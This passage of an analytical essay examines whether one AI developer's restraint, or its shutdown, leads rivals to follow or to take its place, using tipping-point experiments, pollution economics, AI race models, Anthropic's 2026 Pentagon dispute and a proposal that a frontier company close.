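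Rivals might go on counting A after it has closed, but they would probably give it less weight than a developer that still competes with them for engineers and customers. Granovetter's model allows people to give more weight to those they are close to, which can change what they do. In his example, someone with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting, and would normally stay out. But if 20 of the 100 are friends who count twice, and 15 of those friends are rioting, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins in.

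A shutdown could also change the thresholds themselves, by convincing rivals that the danger is real. In the first case, it would have to lower every rival's threshold by one to make up for A's absence. B would then go first, and C, D and E would follow. This could happen, because rivals would find it hard to ignore a company giving up billions of dollars. But E may be hard to convince, since it has so far been willing to move only after nearly everyone else.

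### What happened in the laboratory

Sociologists and economists have tested tipping points with groups of volunteers. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within a group looked at a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's choices and did not know the group's size, but every group soon settled on a single name.

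The researchers then added a few people who were working for them and who always used the same new name. This committed minority made up less than 25% of the group in half the groups, and between 25% and 31% in the other half. In the groups with the smaller minorities, an average of 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In every group with a larger minority, most of the group adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, and in one pair of groups, a single extra person was enough for the minority to succeed. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the threshold depends on how many past encounters people take into account, and it rises slightly if they are attached to the old convention.

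Nobody in that experiment had a reason to prefer one name over another. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studies a norm that becomes harmful. The experiment had 1,020 students in 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each round, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more by choosing blue, and blue became the norm. Then the students' payoffs switched one by one to favour green, until everyone would have been better off if the whole group had switched. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was heaviest for the first people to abandon the norm.

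The tipping threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × *b/p*, where *b* is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and *p* is the largest penalty for failing to match. If the benefit is 14% of the penalty, 43% of the group must deviate before everyone else does better by following. If the benefit is 40% of the penalty, 30% is enough. Someone who expects their own move to speed up the change will act sooner. Their personal threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + *g*) × *b/p*, where *g* is the number of rounds they expect to save. To go first when the tipping threshold is 43%, they would have to expect their move to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. When the threshold is 30%, one and a half rounds are enough.

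Each version of the experiment had six groups:

| Version | Tipping threshold | Groups that abandoned blue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
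| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below about 35% and would not change if it was above that, and it was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions. When students chose the penalty themselves, they set it too high and raised it over time, especially after losing money to a mismatch. Andreoni and colleagues think the students were trying to avoid the costs of the transition.

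The versions that kept the threshold at 43% are the most relevant to first movers. Every student knew how quickly preferences were switching, so hidden opinions cannot explain why the baseline groups stayed with blue. A poll in round 14, by which time most students probably wanted to change, still moved five of the six groups. It seems to have worked by leading students to expect that others were about to act. This suggests that petitions and published tallies can help even where everybody already suspects what everybody else thinks. Instant information about choices, by contrast, reduced the number of attempts at change, probably because it showed would-be leaders at once that nobody else was moving. Similarly, if a company's highly publicised pause attracts no followers, it might discourage the next company from pausing.

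Most of the students who started the change, including those who succeeded, would have earned more if everyone had stuck with blue. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* describes this as a common problem, since moving early often leaves people worse off than moving later, even when everyone has reasons to change. The students who led tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform. Rewarding leaders produced more of them but tipped only three groups, because it did nothing for the students who were almost ready to change and had to move next.

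All this is weak evidence about companies, mainly because both experiments reward matching. Nobody gains by using a different name for a face once the whole group has settled on one, but if five developers hold back a product, the sixth may gain a great deal by selling it. The experiments therefore leave out the temptation that makes restraint difficult.

The committed minority in the naming experiment was also unusually durable, because its members worked for the researchers and did not face bankruptcy, staff departures or pressure from shareholders. The other participants were anonymous equals with a few dollars at stake, whereas AI developers know each other by name and differ greatly in size, and a government can change the rules partway through. A tipping point of 25%, like the one-third claim, means little among six companies. The experiments do support the general shape of Granovetter's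 model, in which a small difference in numbers or costs can separate almost no change from complete change.

### The smallest group that can tip the rest

Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther, who began by studying why airlines invest in security, define a tipping set in *Social Reinforcement* (2007) as a group whose members can, by changing their own choice, make it worthwhile for everyone else to change too. A government or campaigner can concentrate on the smallest such group and leave the others to follow. Their companion article, *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), shows that this is also the cheapest group to win over.

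A tipping set exists only if each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. Suppose ten actors each get 4 from staying as they are, while joining gives them 1 for every other actor that has joined. Four members leave the others indifferent, so it takes five to bring them in. If staying as they are is worth only 0.5, any single actor can tip the whole group. The more an actor loses by joining alone, and the less each new member helps, the larger the tipping set has to be.

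This disagreement is the same as the one over whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, a rival's restraint removes a reason to rush, so restraint encourages more restraint, and there can be a tipping set, a group of companies whose example is enough to bring the others along. If each company that holds back instead leaves a bigger prize for those still racing, restraint gives rivals more reason to race, and there may be no tipping set.

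When reinforcement exists and each actor has the same effect on every other actor, the smallest tipping set consists of the actors with the largest effect on everyone else's payoff. Among AI developers, those are probably the leaders, because their rivals are afraid of losing to them. On Alberto's reading of the industry, that would mean OpenAI and Anthropic. A trailing company that held back would add one to the count in a threshold model but do little to relieve the pressure on the others.

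First movers can also make restraint cheaper for others. Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, describe how the United States took the lead out of petrol, which required finding a new additive, redesigning engines and converting refineries. The United States solved the first two problems, and Japanese and European carmakers had to build the new engines anyway to sell cars there, so other countries had only the refineries left to pay for. Italy's petrol stations served German tourists who needed unleaded petrol, so much of the work was done before Italy formally adopted it. Heal and Kunreuther acknowledge that nobody has formally studied the Italian case. A developer that works out how to contain its agents safely and publishes the method could lower its rivals' costs in a similar way, but one that only declines to build a model leaves them little to reuse.

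Heal and Kunreuther argue that a tipping set exists in climate policy if joining a treaty gets cheaper as more countries join, while the cost of staying out does not fall and eventually exceeds the cost of joining. They mention tariffs on imports from countries outside the treaty as one way to arrange this. AI has little that corresponds to such a tariff, although large customers and governments could create one by refusing to buy from developers that ignored a safeguard. Commitment alone isn't enough to make others follow. The European Union had cut its own emissions and recruited others to do the same, but the world did not follow, so Heal and Kunreuther conclude that it was not a tipping set by itself, though it might be part of one.

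In their most surprising example, only the actor that gets the most from staying out can start a full cascade. Each of ten numbered actors gets 0.91 times its own number by staying out, so actor one gets 0.91 and actor ten gets 9.1. Joining again gives an actor 1 for every other member. If actor ten joins, actor one prefers 1 to 0.91 and joins too, then actor two prefers 2 to 1.82, and so on through actor nine. Actor five, for instance, would bring in only the first four, because actor six gets 5.46 by staying out and 5 by joining. Yet actor ten ends up with 9 instead of 9.1, so someone would have to pay or compel it to join. If it later left, the others would leave one by one.

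The six developers behave similarly. In the second case, where A is stuck alone, persuading any one of the other five is enough to tip at least three more. B would need help only until C, D and E had followed, because it would then be content with the result. Persuading F, the company that never joins voluntarily, brings in all six. But F has only five rivals and wants six to be restrained, so whoever persuaded it would have to keep up the payment or pressure for as long as the restraint was meant to last.

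## Do rivals follow or fill the gap?

Tipping sets and the six-developer example both assume that one company's restraint makes restraint more attractive to the others. Economists call such choices strategic complements, because the more one party does something, the more the others want to do it, as is usually true of dressing formally for a meeting. With strategic substitutes, the more one party does, the less the others want to do. In a shared flat, for example, once one person has washed up, there is less left for anyone else.

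The response coefficient, *r*, is how much rivals change their risky activity for each unit the first mover gives up. It is positive if they fill the gap and negative if they follow. If a developer gives up 10 units, its rivals change theirs by 10*r*, so the total changes by 10*r* − 10.

| *r* | Change by rivals | Change in total | What rivals do |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −5 | −15 | Follow part of the way |
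| 0 | 0 | −10 | Take no notice |
| 0.6 | +6 | −4 | Fill part of the gap |
| 1 | +10 | 0 | Replace the first mover fully |
| 1.2 | +12 | +2 | Add more than the first mover gave up |

The replaceability argument is the claim that *r* is 1. Premise 2, that rivals act the same whatever the first mover does, could mean *r* is 0 or 1, depending on where the danger comes from. If every company's activity adds to the danger, as every badly contained test of an agent does, the first mover's refusal leaves the world 10 units safer, so *r* is 0. If the danger comes from a certain system existing at all, a rival that builds it anyway creates all the danger the first mover avoided, so *r* is 1. Anthropic's warning that the least protected developers would set the pace implies an *r* above 1, because activity that moves to a careless company becomes more dangerous.

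### Emission cuts that others offset

Economists have studied this question for decades in the case of pollution. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens when one country cuts its emissions of a global pollutant by more than its own interest requires. As Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, restate his model, each country cuts emissions until cutting one more unit would cost it more than it would gain. If one country cuts further, each remaining unit of pollution does less harm, so the other countries gain less from their own cuts and cut less. This offsets only part of the extra cut, because the last unit each of them cuts becomes cheaper as they cut less.

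In Sturm and Weimann's version, one country cuts 30 units and each of four others cuts 47, a total of 218. If the first country comes to value clean air more, it cuts 40, the others cut 46 each, and the total rises to 224. The leader's 10 extra units therefore add only 6 to the total, so *r* is 0.4. By the same formula, *r* would be 0.76 with nineteen followers instead of four. The more rivals a first mover has, the larger the share of its extra cuts they offset, though in this model they never offset all of them.

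Hoel's result is worse if the countries then negotiate. An early cut weakens the leading country's bargaining position, and the countries end up cutting less in total than if it had waited, so *r* is above 1 over the whole process. According to *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003), Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to push their own government into going first. Similarly, an AI developer that pauses before talks on pacing might have nothing left to offer, whereas Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably do so leaves it something to bargain with.

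Hoel set aside whether one country's cuts might lead others to cut too. Sturm and Weimann tested this with 120 economics students in groups of five, who played ten rounds after a lesson on the theory. In half the groups everyone chose at once, and their choices settled close to Hoel's prediction. In the other twelve groups one student chose first and the others saw the choice. Standard theory predicts that such a leader will cut less, leaving more of the work to the followers. But in ten of the twelve groups, the leader cut about as much as would have been best for the whole group.

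In three groups the followers did the same until at least the second-to-last round, but in seven most of them exploited the leader. Total cuts averaged 282 to 297 in the versions with a leader and 247 to 252 in those without one, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few groups. Groups whose leaders cut more also had followers who cut more, but the leaders may not have caused this, since a leader whose followers cheat is likely to give up. Leading did not raise the leader's profit.

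Pollution may also be a poor guide to AI because the harm may grow differently. In Hoel's model, each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the last, so when one country cuts its emissions, others ease off on their own cuts. If the first steps beyond what is safe do most of the damage in AI, one company's restraint gives the others no such reason to relax.

### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, assuming it would be powerful enough that each team would skimp on safety to finish first. More teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely, so a laggard that drops out should make the race safer. But a leader that slows down could make it more dangerous, because a competitor can then catch up, and frontrunners in the model take more risks when a competitor is close.

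Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, make the same point about close competitors and describe how a race to the bottom unfolds. One company spends less on safety in order to move faster, the others fall behind, and they cut their own safety spending to catch up. This contradicts premise 2, because each rival's conduct depends on the others', although people often cite it as a reason why nobody can hold back alone. Greater care might spread in the same way, though a company relieved of pressure may simply keep its lead without becoming more careful.

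Askell and colleagues compare the payoffs a company expects from cooperating and from defecting, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. The three cases below use invented payoffs for developer B, whose rival A either holds back or races.

| Case | If A holds back, B gets | If A races, B gets | B's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 5 by holding back, 4 by racing | 0 by holding back, 2 by racing | Copy A |
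| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 by holding back, 6 by racing | 0 by holding back, 2 by racing | Race either way |
| Anti-coordination | 5 by holding back, 8 by racing | 3 by holding back, 0 by racing | Do the opposite of A |

In the stag hunt, B holds back if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to hold back, so a first mover can help by making its restraint believable. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races however much it trusts A. In the anti-coordination game, B races if it thinks A is more than half likely to hold back, so believable restraint can make B race. That game could arise if two racing companies would ruin each other but one racing alone would take the whole market. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in B's payoff for racing alone, so raising it from 4 to 6 is enough to stop B from following.

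In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues model two developers who choose between a safe way of working and an unsafe one that is cheaper and faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an accident may wipe out everything an unsafe developer has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy pays better. If the unsafe way is 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance of an accident. Above about 78%, safe working spreads unaided. Below about 33%, the developers are collectively better off taking the risk. Between the two, they would all gain from working safely, but unsafe working takes over, and a lone safe developer merely loses the prize.

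Han and colleagues propose voluntary safety pledges that bind only if both sides agree, with a penalty that slows down any developer that breaks one. Developers that refuse to sign can take risks without punishment. In the middle range, this produced more safety than punishment alone, and it did not suppress risk-taking where the risk was worth it. The model assumes that an accident harms only the developer that caused it, and it counts only developers' welfare, so it fits a faulty product better than a catastrophe.

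*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a race of this kind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a companion test on language models, gives the rules. A safe step moves a player forward by 1, and an unsafe step moves them forward by 1.5 but brings a growing risk of a setback. After the fifth round, each later round has a 20% chance of being the last, and whoever is ahead at the end takes the prize. People's appetite for risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices. They also took risks because they were falling behind, responding to their opponent, or continuing as they had begun. A leader that slows down may therefore lead a follower to take fewer risks, until the leader itself falls behind.

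### Why expectations can decide the outcome

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Only the leader's position determines this risk, so a laggard's slowdown does not reduce it directly.

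A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Racing instead of keeping pace with safety makes a company faster by 1 − *g*. If it expects its rival to match its choice, racing adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to its profit growth, because the rival's extra progress offsets part of the gain. If it expects the rival to race regardless, racing adds the full (1 − *g*)*α*. It races if the added profit growth exceeds the rate of danger.

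One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1:

- If the danger is below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain pacing and the stable outcome is a race.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, and both companies would be better off pacing.
- Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does.

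A company that believes premise 2 will therefore tolerate twice as much danger before slowing down as a company that expects its rival to respond. When the danger is between those two thresholds, the belief is self-fulfilling, because two companies that each expect the other to race will both race.

Their example sets the danger at 0.9 and gives one company a small lead. The leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing to the speed of safety research while its rival races throughout, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races. If the rival intends to pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads both to pace permanently. In either case the rival races at full speed until it catches up, so measuring *r* during the first months could not distinguish a rival that was about to follow from one that never would.

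In the model, a laggard's prospects are worse, because slowing down makes the leader less inclined to wait for it. Timing matters for the leader too. If the frontier is already far beyond what is safe, the leader would lose so much by waiting that it prefers to keep racing.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If companies see each other's models only on release, one can build a lead in private before the other reacts. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between building and release is short enough. *Racing to the precipice* concludes the opposite, that the more teams know about each other, the greater the danger. This is probably because its teams decide once and cannot respond to what they see afterwards. Frontier developers make such decisions repeatedly, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's version.

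The model is still quite simplified. It has only two companies, with identical profit formulas, and safety research in it advances at the same speed whether or not they slow down. A third company that believed the danger wasn't real could overtake both.

### What moves *r* up or down

The models and the pollution research suggest five influences on how an AI developer's rivals will respond:

- *Spare compute and staff.* A rival can replace the first mover's work only if it has the chips and engineers to do so. If rivals are already using everything they have, *r* stays low for a while. A first mover that shuts down releases its own chips and engineers, which pushes *r* up.
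- *Customers who switch.* Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, separate free riding, where others relax because somebody else has cut emissions, from leakage, where the polluting activity moves elsewhere. Customers who leave a restrained developer are a form of leakage, and the money they bring helps a rival to build its next model.
- *The size of the lead.* A leader that is a year ahead can slow for some months without being overtaken. If its rivals are a few weeks behind, one of them can take first place, and the prize for racing alone is at its largest.
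- *Shared fear of an accident.* A rival that expects to suffer from a disaster has its own reason to welcome a slowdown. One that doesn't believe in the danger will respond only if the first mover changes its mind. Brandt (2003) shows that a country can bring others along by cutting emissions if this reveals that cuts are cheap for everyone, and Brandt (2013) shows the same for a cut that reveals how bad the damage will be.
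- *Expected regulation.* Companies that expect a law may adopt its requirements early, since they will have to comply anyway, and Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt governments. But if companies expect a cap on what they may build, they have a reason to build it first.

A first mover has to estimate in advance how others will respond. Brandt (2003) argues that the country most likely to go first is the one most optimistic about those responses, so it probably expects too much. The same bias would affect a group of AI developers, where the most optimistic company would move first.

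### Who took the work that Anthropic refused

In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI labs to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic was willing to do other military work and had a contract worth up to $200 million, but it insisted on exceptions for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bond and Brumfiel (2026), in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, reported that the Pentagon denied any intention of using AI in those two ways but still would not accept the limits.

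Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk, which he said barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement later that day.

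OpenAI said its agreement contained both of Anthropic's limits and a third, against automated high-risk decisions. But The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* explains that OpenAI accepted "all lawful use" and relied on technical safeguards, while Anthropic had rejected that clause because it thought existing law had loopholes. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) noted that the surveillance limit covered the "unconstrained" collection of Americans' private information but not public information, which could also feed mass surveillance. Critics also feared that the Pentagon could change the provision on autonomous weapons at will.

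OpenAI disputed that its terms were weaker. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, the company claimed its agreement had more safeguards than any other for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. Altman said Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". Outsiders cannot easily tell whose terms are stronger, because the test would be a use that is lawful but crosses one of the red lines.

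Other suppliers filled the gap. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements to put the technology of seven companies on its classified networks. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection AI. Google had already dropped its earlier pledge on weapons. There is no sign that any of the seven joined Anthropic in refusing the "all lawful" clause. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed*, more than 300 Google employees and 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their companies to hold Anthropic's line, but both companies still reached agreements with the Pentagon.

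For military AI work as a whole, then, *r* was probably close to 1. It may even have been higher, because newer suppliers said the Pentagon had cut the time it took to bring them onto classified networks from 18 months or more to under three. Replacement took time, though. The government gave agencies six months to stop using Claude, and eWeek reported that the US military used it during air strikes on Iran hours after the ban. Pentagon staff told Reuters they thought the alternatives were inferior. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

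Outsiders can't calculate *r* for the two uses Anthropic ruled out, because it depends on what the Pentagon does with the other companies' models. But Anthropic's refusal seems to have affected what OpenAI felt it had to promise. Altman endorsed the red lines on the day of the deadline, and OpenAI published details of its contract to try to win back trust after users sided with Anthropic. This is partial evidence of a norm, because OpenAI justified itself by Anthropic's standard but accepted the clause Anthropic had refused.

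The dispute differs from a race to build a more capable model in two ways, both of which raise *r*. Several companies could already supply the product the Pentagon wanted, so replacing the supplier required a contract and some integration work rather than a new training run. The buyer was also a government that could punish a supplier for the terms it set. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials usually reserve the label for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. In the terms of Askell and colleagues, the government increased what a company loses by holding back alone, which gives every other company a reason not to hold back.

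The courts only partly limited what Anthropic lost by refusing. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic more widely for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But in late September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

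## Shutting down or leading by example: what a costly refusal tells others

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms lost it government work and got it labelled a supply-chain risk. Accepting losses like these can persuade onlookers that a company means what it says, since an insincere one would probably have signed. An AI developer worried about the technology's dangers could close down so that the world takes them seriously, or stay at the frontier and try to get the rest of the industry to follow its example. Economists' research on when a sacrifice convinces people helps in judging these two plans.

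### Why followers believe a sacrifice

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader who can't give orders gets rational people to follow her when she has reasons to mislead them. Suppose she knows whether a project is worth her team's effort and they don't. She earns more whenever they work harder, so she would praise even a poor project, and they discount what she says. In Hermalin's solution, summarised in *Leading the Ignorant*, the leader visibly works hard when the return is high. If she would lose by working that hard on a poor project, her team can infer from her effort that this one is good. She can also convince them by giving something up, which economists call leading by sacrifice. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002), in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, object that the model leaves out leaders who inspire people.

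Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested the idea on 192 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played 18 rounds in changing anonymous pairs, each with a leader and a follower. Each player could keep 40 pence or give it up for a contribution that paid each of the two players 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability. The leader always knew which amount it would be.

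When the amount is 30 pence, each player gets 60 pence if both contribute, but either player earns 10 pence more by keeping the 40, whatever the other does. If the follower doesn't know the amount and sees the leader contribute, the follower can rule out zero. The two remaining amounts average 45 pence, so the follower would earn more on average by contributing than by keeping the 40. A leader who expects this should contribute at 30 pence as well as at 60.

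The researchers ran four versions, with four sessions of each. The most that the players in one session could contribute was 216.

| Does the follower know the amount? | Does the follower see the leader's choice? | Leaders contributing at 30p | Followers contributing at 30p | Average contributions per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15% | 29% | 76.75 |
| No | Yes | 75% | 64% | 117.25 |
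| Yes | No | 16% | 27% | 86.50 |
| Yes | Yes | 27% | 9% | 80.75 |

Uninformed followers who saw the leader contribute also contributed 81% of the time, and total contributions rose by about half. At 30 pence, a third of informed followers reciprocated when the leader contributed. None did when the leader didn't contribute, which was the more common case. Seeing the leader's choice made no significant difference to total contributions in informed groups. So in this experiment, leading by example worked mainly by giving followers information.

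In a different test, Meidinger and Villeval's *Leadership by Signaling in Teams* found that reciprocity mattered more than information. Potters and colleagues attribute the difference to the design, because Meidinger and Villeval's game was more complicated and the same people met repeatedly. Frontier developers also meet repeatedly, so reciprocity may matter more among them than it did in Nottingham.

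Leading by example was also easier in the Nottingham game than it would be in the AI industry. Followers who copied a contribution earned 91 pence on average, against 86 for those who didn't, so following was slightly in their own interest. A rival that stopped building would give up far more. A leader who knew that the amount was zero gained nothing by pretending otherwise, whereas an AI developer gains if its rivals stop, whether or not the danger is real. Potters and colleagues add that if one person's contribution makes others contribute less, as in Hoel's model of pollution, letting someone go first will often reduce total contributions.

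### When a refusal carries information

Others can learn from an AI developer's refusal to build only if three conditions hold. They must see the refusal, it must require a sacrifice that an unworried company would not make, and they must think the company knows something they don't.

The condition about cost is the hardest to meet. Let *C* be what the company loses by refusing. Let *P* be what it gains from refusing even if there is no danger, such as good publicity, keen recruits or rivals who slow down. Let *D* be its further gain if the danger is real, such as escaping a disaster that would ruin it too. An unworried company refuses when *P* is greater than *C*, and a worried one when *P* + *D* is greater than *C*. The refusal therefore distinguishes a worried company from an unworried one only when *P* < *C* < *P* + *D*.

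In an invented example, *C* is 10, *P* is 3 and *D* is 12. The worried company gains 15 by refusing and gives up 10, so it refuses. The unworried one would gain only 3, so it keeps building. If *P*, which covers publicity and the rest, is 11, both refuse and outsiders learn nothing. The same happens if the company is failing anyway and gives up only 2. If *C* is 20, neither refuses, so a company that keeps building may still be worried. A full shutdown means giving up the most, so it is the most convincing refusal and also the one a worried company is least likely to make.

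Whether the condition about knowledge is met depends on who is watching. Governments, investors and the public can't easily test unreleased models, so they resemble the uninformed followers. Rivals have their own models and safety tests, so they are more like the informed followers, who took little notice of the leader. Governments should therefore learn more from a refusal than competitors do, unless the company that refuses is well ahead and has seen behaviour that its rivals' models don't yet show. The reaction to Mythos is consistent with this, since a German official called for a new safety institute and there is no similar evidence that a rival held back.

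Even a convincing refusal shows only what the company believes. One reader of the shutdown proposal discussed below thought enough people would dismiss that belief as a delusion that a dozen new companies would start up to fill the gap.

### The model Anthropic kept to itself

Hardly anyone saw Anthropic's costly refusal to release the first version of Claude. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) confirms that the company trained the model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead. By the time that document came out in March 2023, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* dates Amodei's decision to the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees, and reports that he wanted to avoid setting off a race.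 OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later.

In the meantime, OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's project. According to Inside Retail, OpenAI's managers had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, but in mid-November 2022 the rumours prompted Altman to tell staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. One person remembered the deadline as two weeks. The account relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, OpenAI saw a rival's strong chatbot as a threat, and either didn't know that the rival was holding it back or didn't care.

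In early 2026 Amodei said that the world had "probably gained a few months" from the decision, and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it, as NDTV reported. This is consistent with the story about the rumour. A release in mid-2022 might have started the race then, and perfect secrecy might have delayed ChatGPT until the following March. The decision would then have gained some time, part of which was lost to the leak, though nobody can check either amount.

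Some people did eventually learn from the sacrifice. Perrigo found that many in the AI safety community gave Amodei more credit than Altman, though both had issued similar warnings, because they took the withheld model as a sign of commitment. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a 2023 paper that contrasted Anthropic's delay with the launch of ChatGPT, reportedly to Altman's annoyance. But these people drew their conclusions after the race had begun. If Anthropic had announced in 2022 that it was holding back a model for safety reasons, others could have considered its reasons as well as the model's capability. The announcement would also have confirmed to every competitor that such a model was possible.

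### The argument for closing a company

In June 2026 Michael Dickens proposed a refusal that nobody could miss. In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, he asks any one of the leading companies to close and to announce that it doesn't want to be responsible for building the thing that kills everyone. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe, and the risk that it ends the human race is too high to accept.
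2. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed for this reason, governments would find it hard to ignore and would take the risk more seriously.
3. Other companies would take safety more seriously too. At least three have suggested that they might prefer to slow down but that the others would plough ahead. One company's exit would show that coordination might be possible.
4. The world would lose little safety research. Dickens thinks that the companies' research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that much useful research doesn't need frontier models.
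5. Staying in the race is worse. The companies admit that competition stops them slowing down, and he sees no reason why that would change later.

Dickens thinks a shutdown has a better chance of bringing about cooperation or sensible laws than racing ahead with "a dash of safety research on the side", though he doesn't claim that a shutdown would probably succeed. He sees almost no chance that any company will shut down.

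Most of the objections concern step 2. In the discussion under the post, one reader predicted that people would say the company was making excuses because it knew it couldn't win. In the terms used above, they would think shutting down cost it almost nothing. A reader elsewhere thought that only OpenAI or Anthropic could escape this reaction, because the public would take any other company's exit as a sign that the AI bubble was bursting.

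Another reader imagined running a rival company, "EvilAI", the day after the shutdown. They would tell investors that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that EvilAI had a new technique for doing the same work safely. This objection is more serious than doubts about sincerity, because it holds even if the rival and its investors believe the announcement. A refusal on grounds of danger also reveals that the technology works, which is good news to a competitor who isn't afraid. The response coefficient could then rise above 1, and the rumours of 2022 suggest that competitors do react this way.

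Step 3 has the counting problem, since a company that has closed no longer counts as a restrained rival. One reader also asked why, if coordination were possible, the company had stopped alone. Another answered that its sacrifice could give the rest a focal point, an obvious choice that people can settle on without negotiating. That might work for rivals who already want to stop, but it gives the others no reason to.

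On step 4, Anthropic argued in 2023 that some dangers may appear only in models near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that compelling evidence of danger is probably impossible to get without large models. On this view, a company that leaves would gradually lose its claim to know something others don't. Dickens replies that it could study existing models, make deals for access to newer ones, and spend its whole budget on safety and coordination until the money ran out. Amodei strengthened this reply, perhaps unintentionally, in his September essay. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a company that stopped at today's level would have plenty to study.

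Money is a more serious problem than material, because a closed company has no revenue to pay for computing. The company would also lose influence, because it couldn't match a rival's safeguards or compete with other developers for recruits, and its advice to governments would become less useful as its knowledge became outdated.

Readers also disagreed about what would become of the company's property. One expected the US government to demand its models, chips and research on national security grounds and give them to the best-connected contractor. Someone replied that this was about as likely as not, and doubted that officials could assemble a team as good as the one that had left. On this view, most of the benefit comes from researchers refusing to keep making models more capable, so a shutdown would achieve little beyond the effect of its announcement if they all moved to a competitor.

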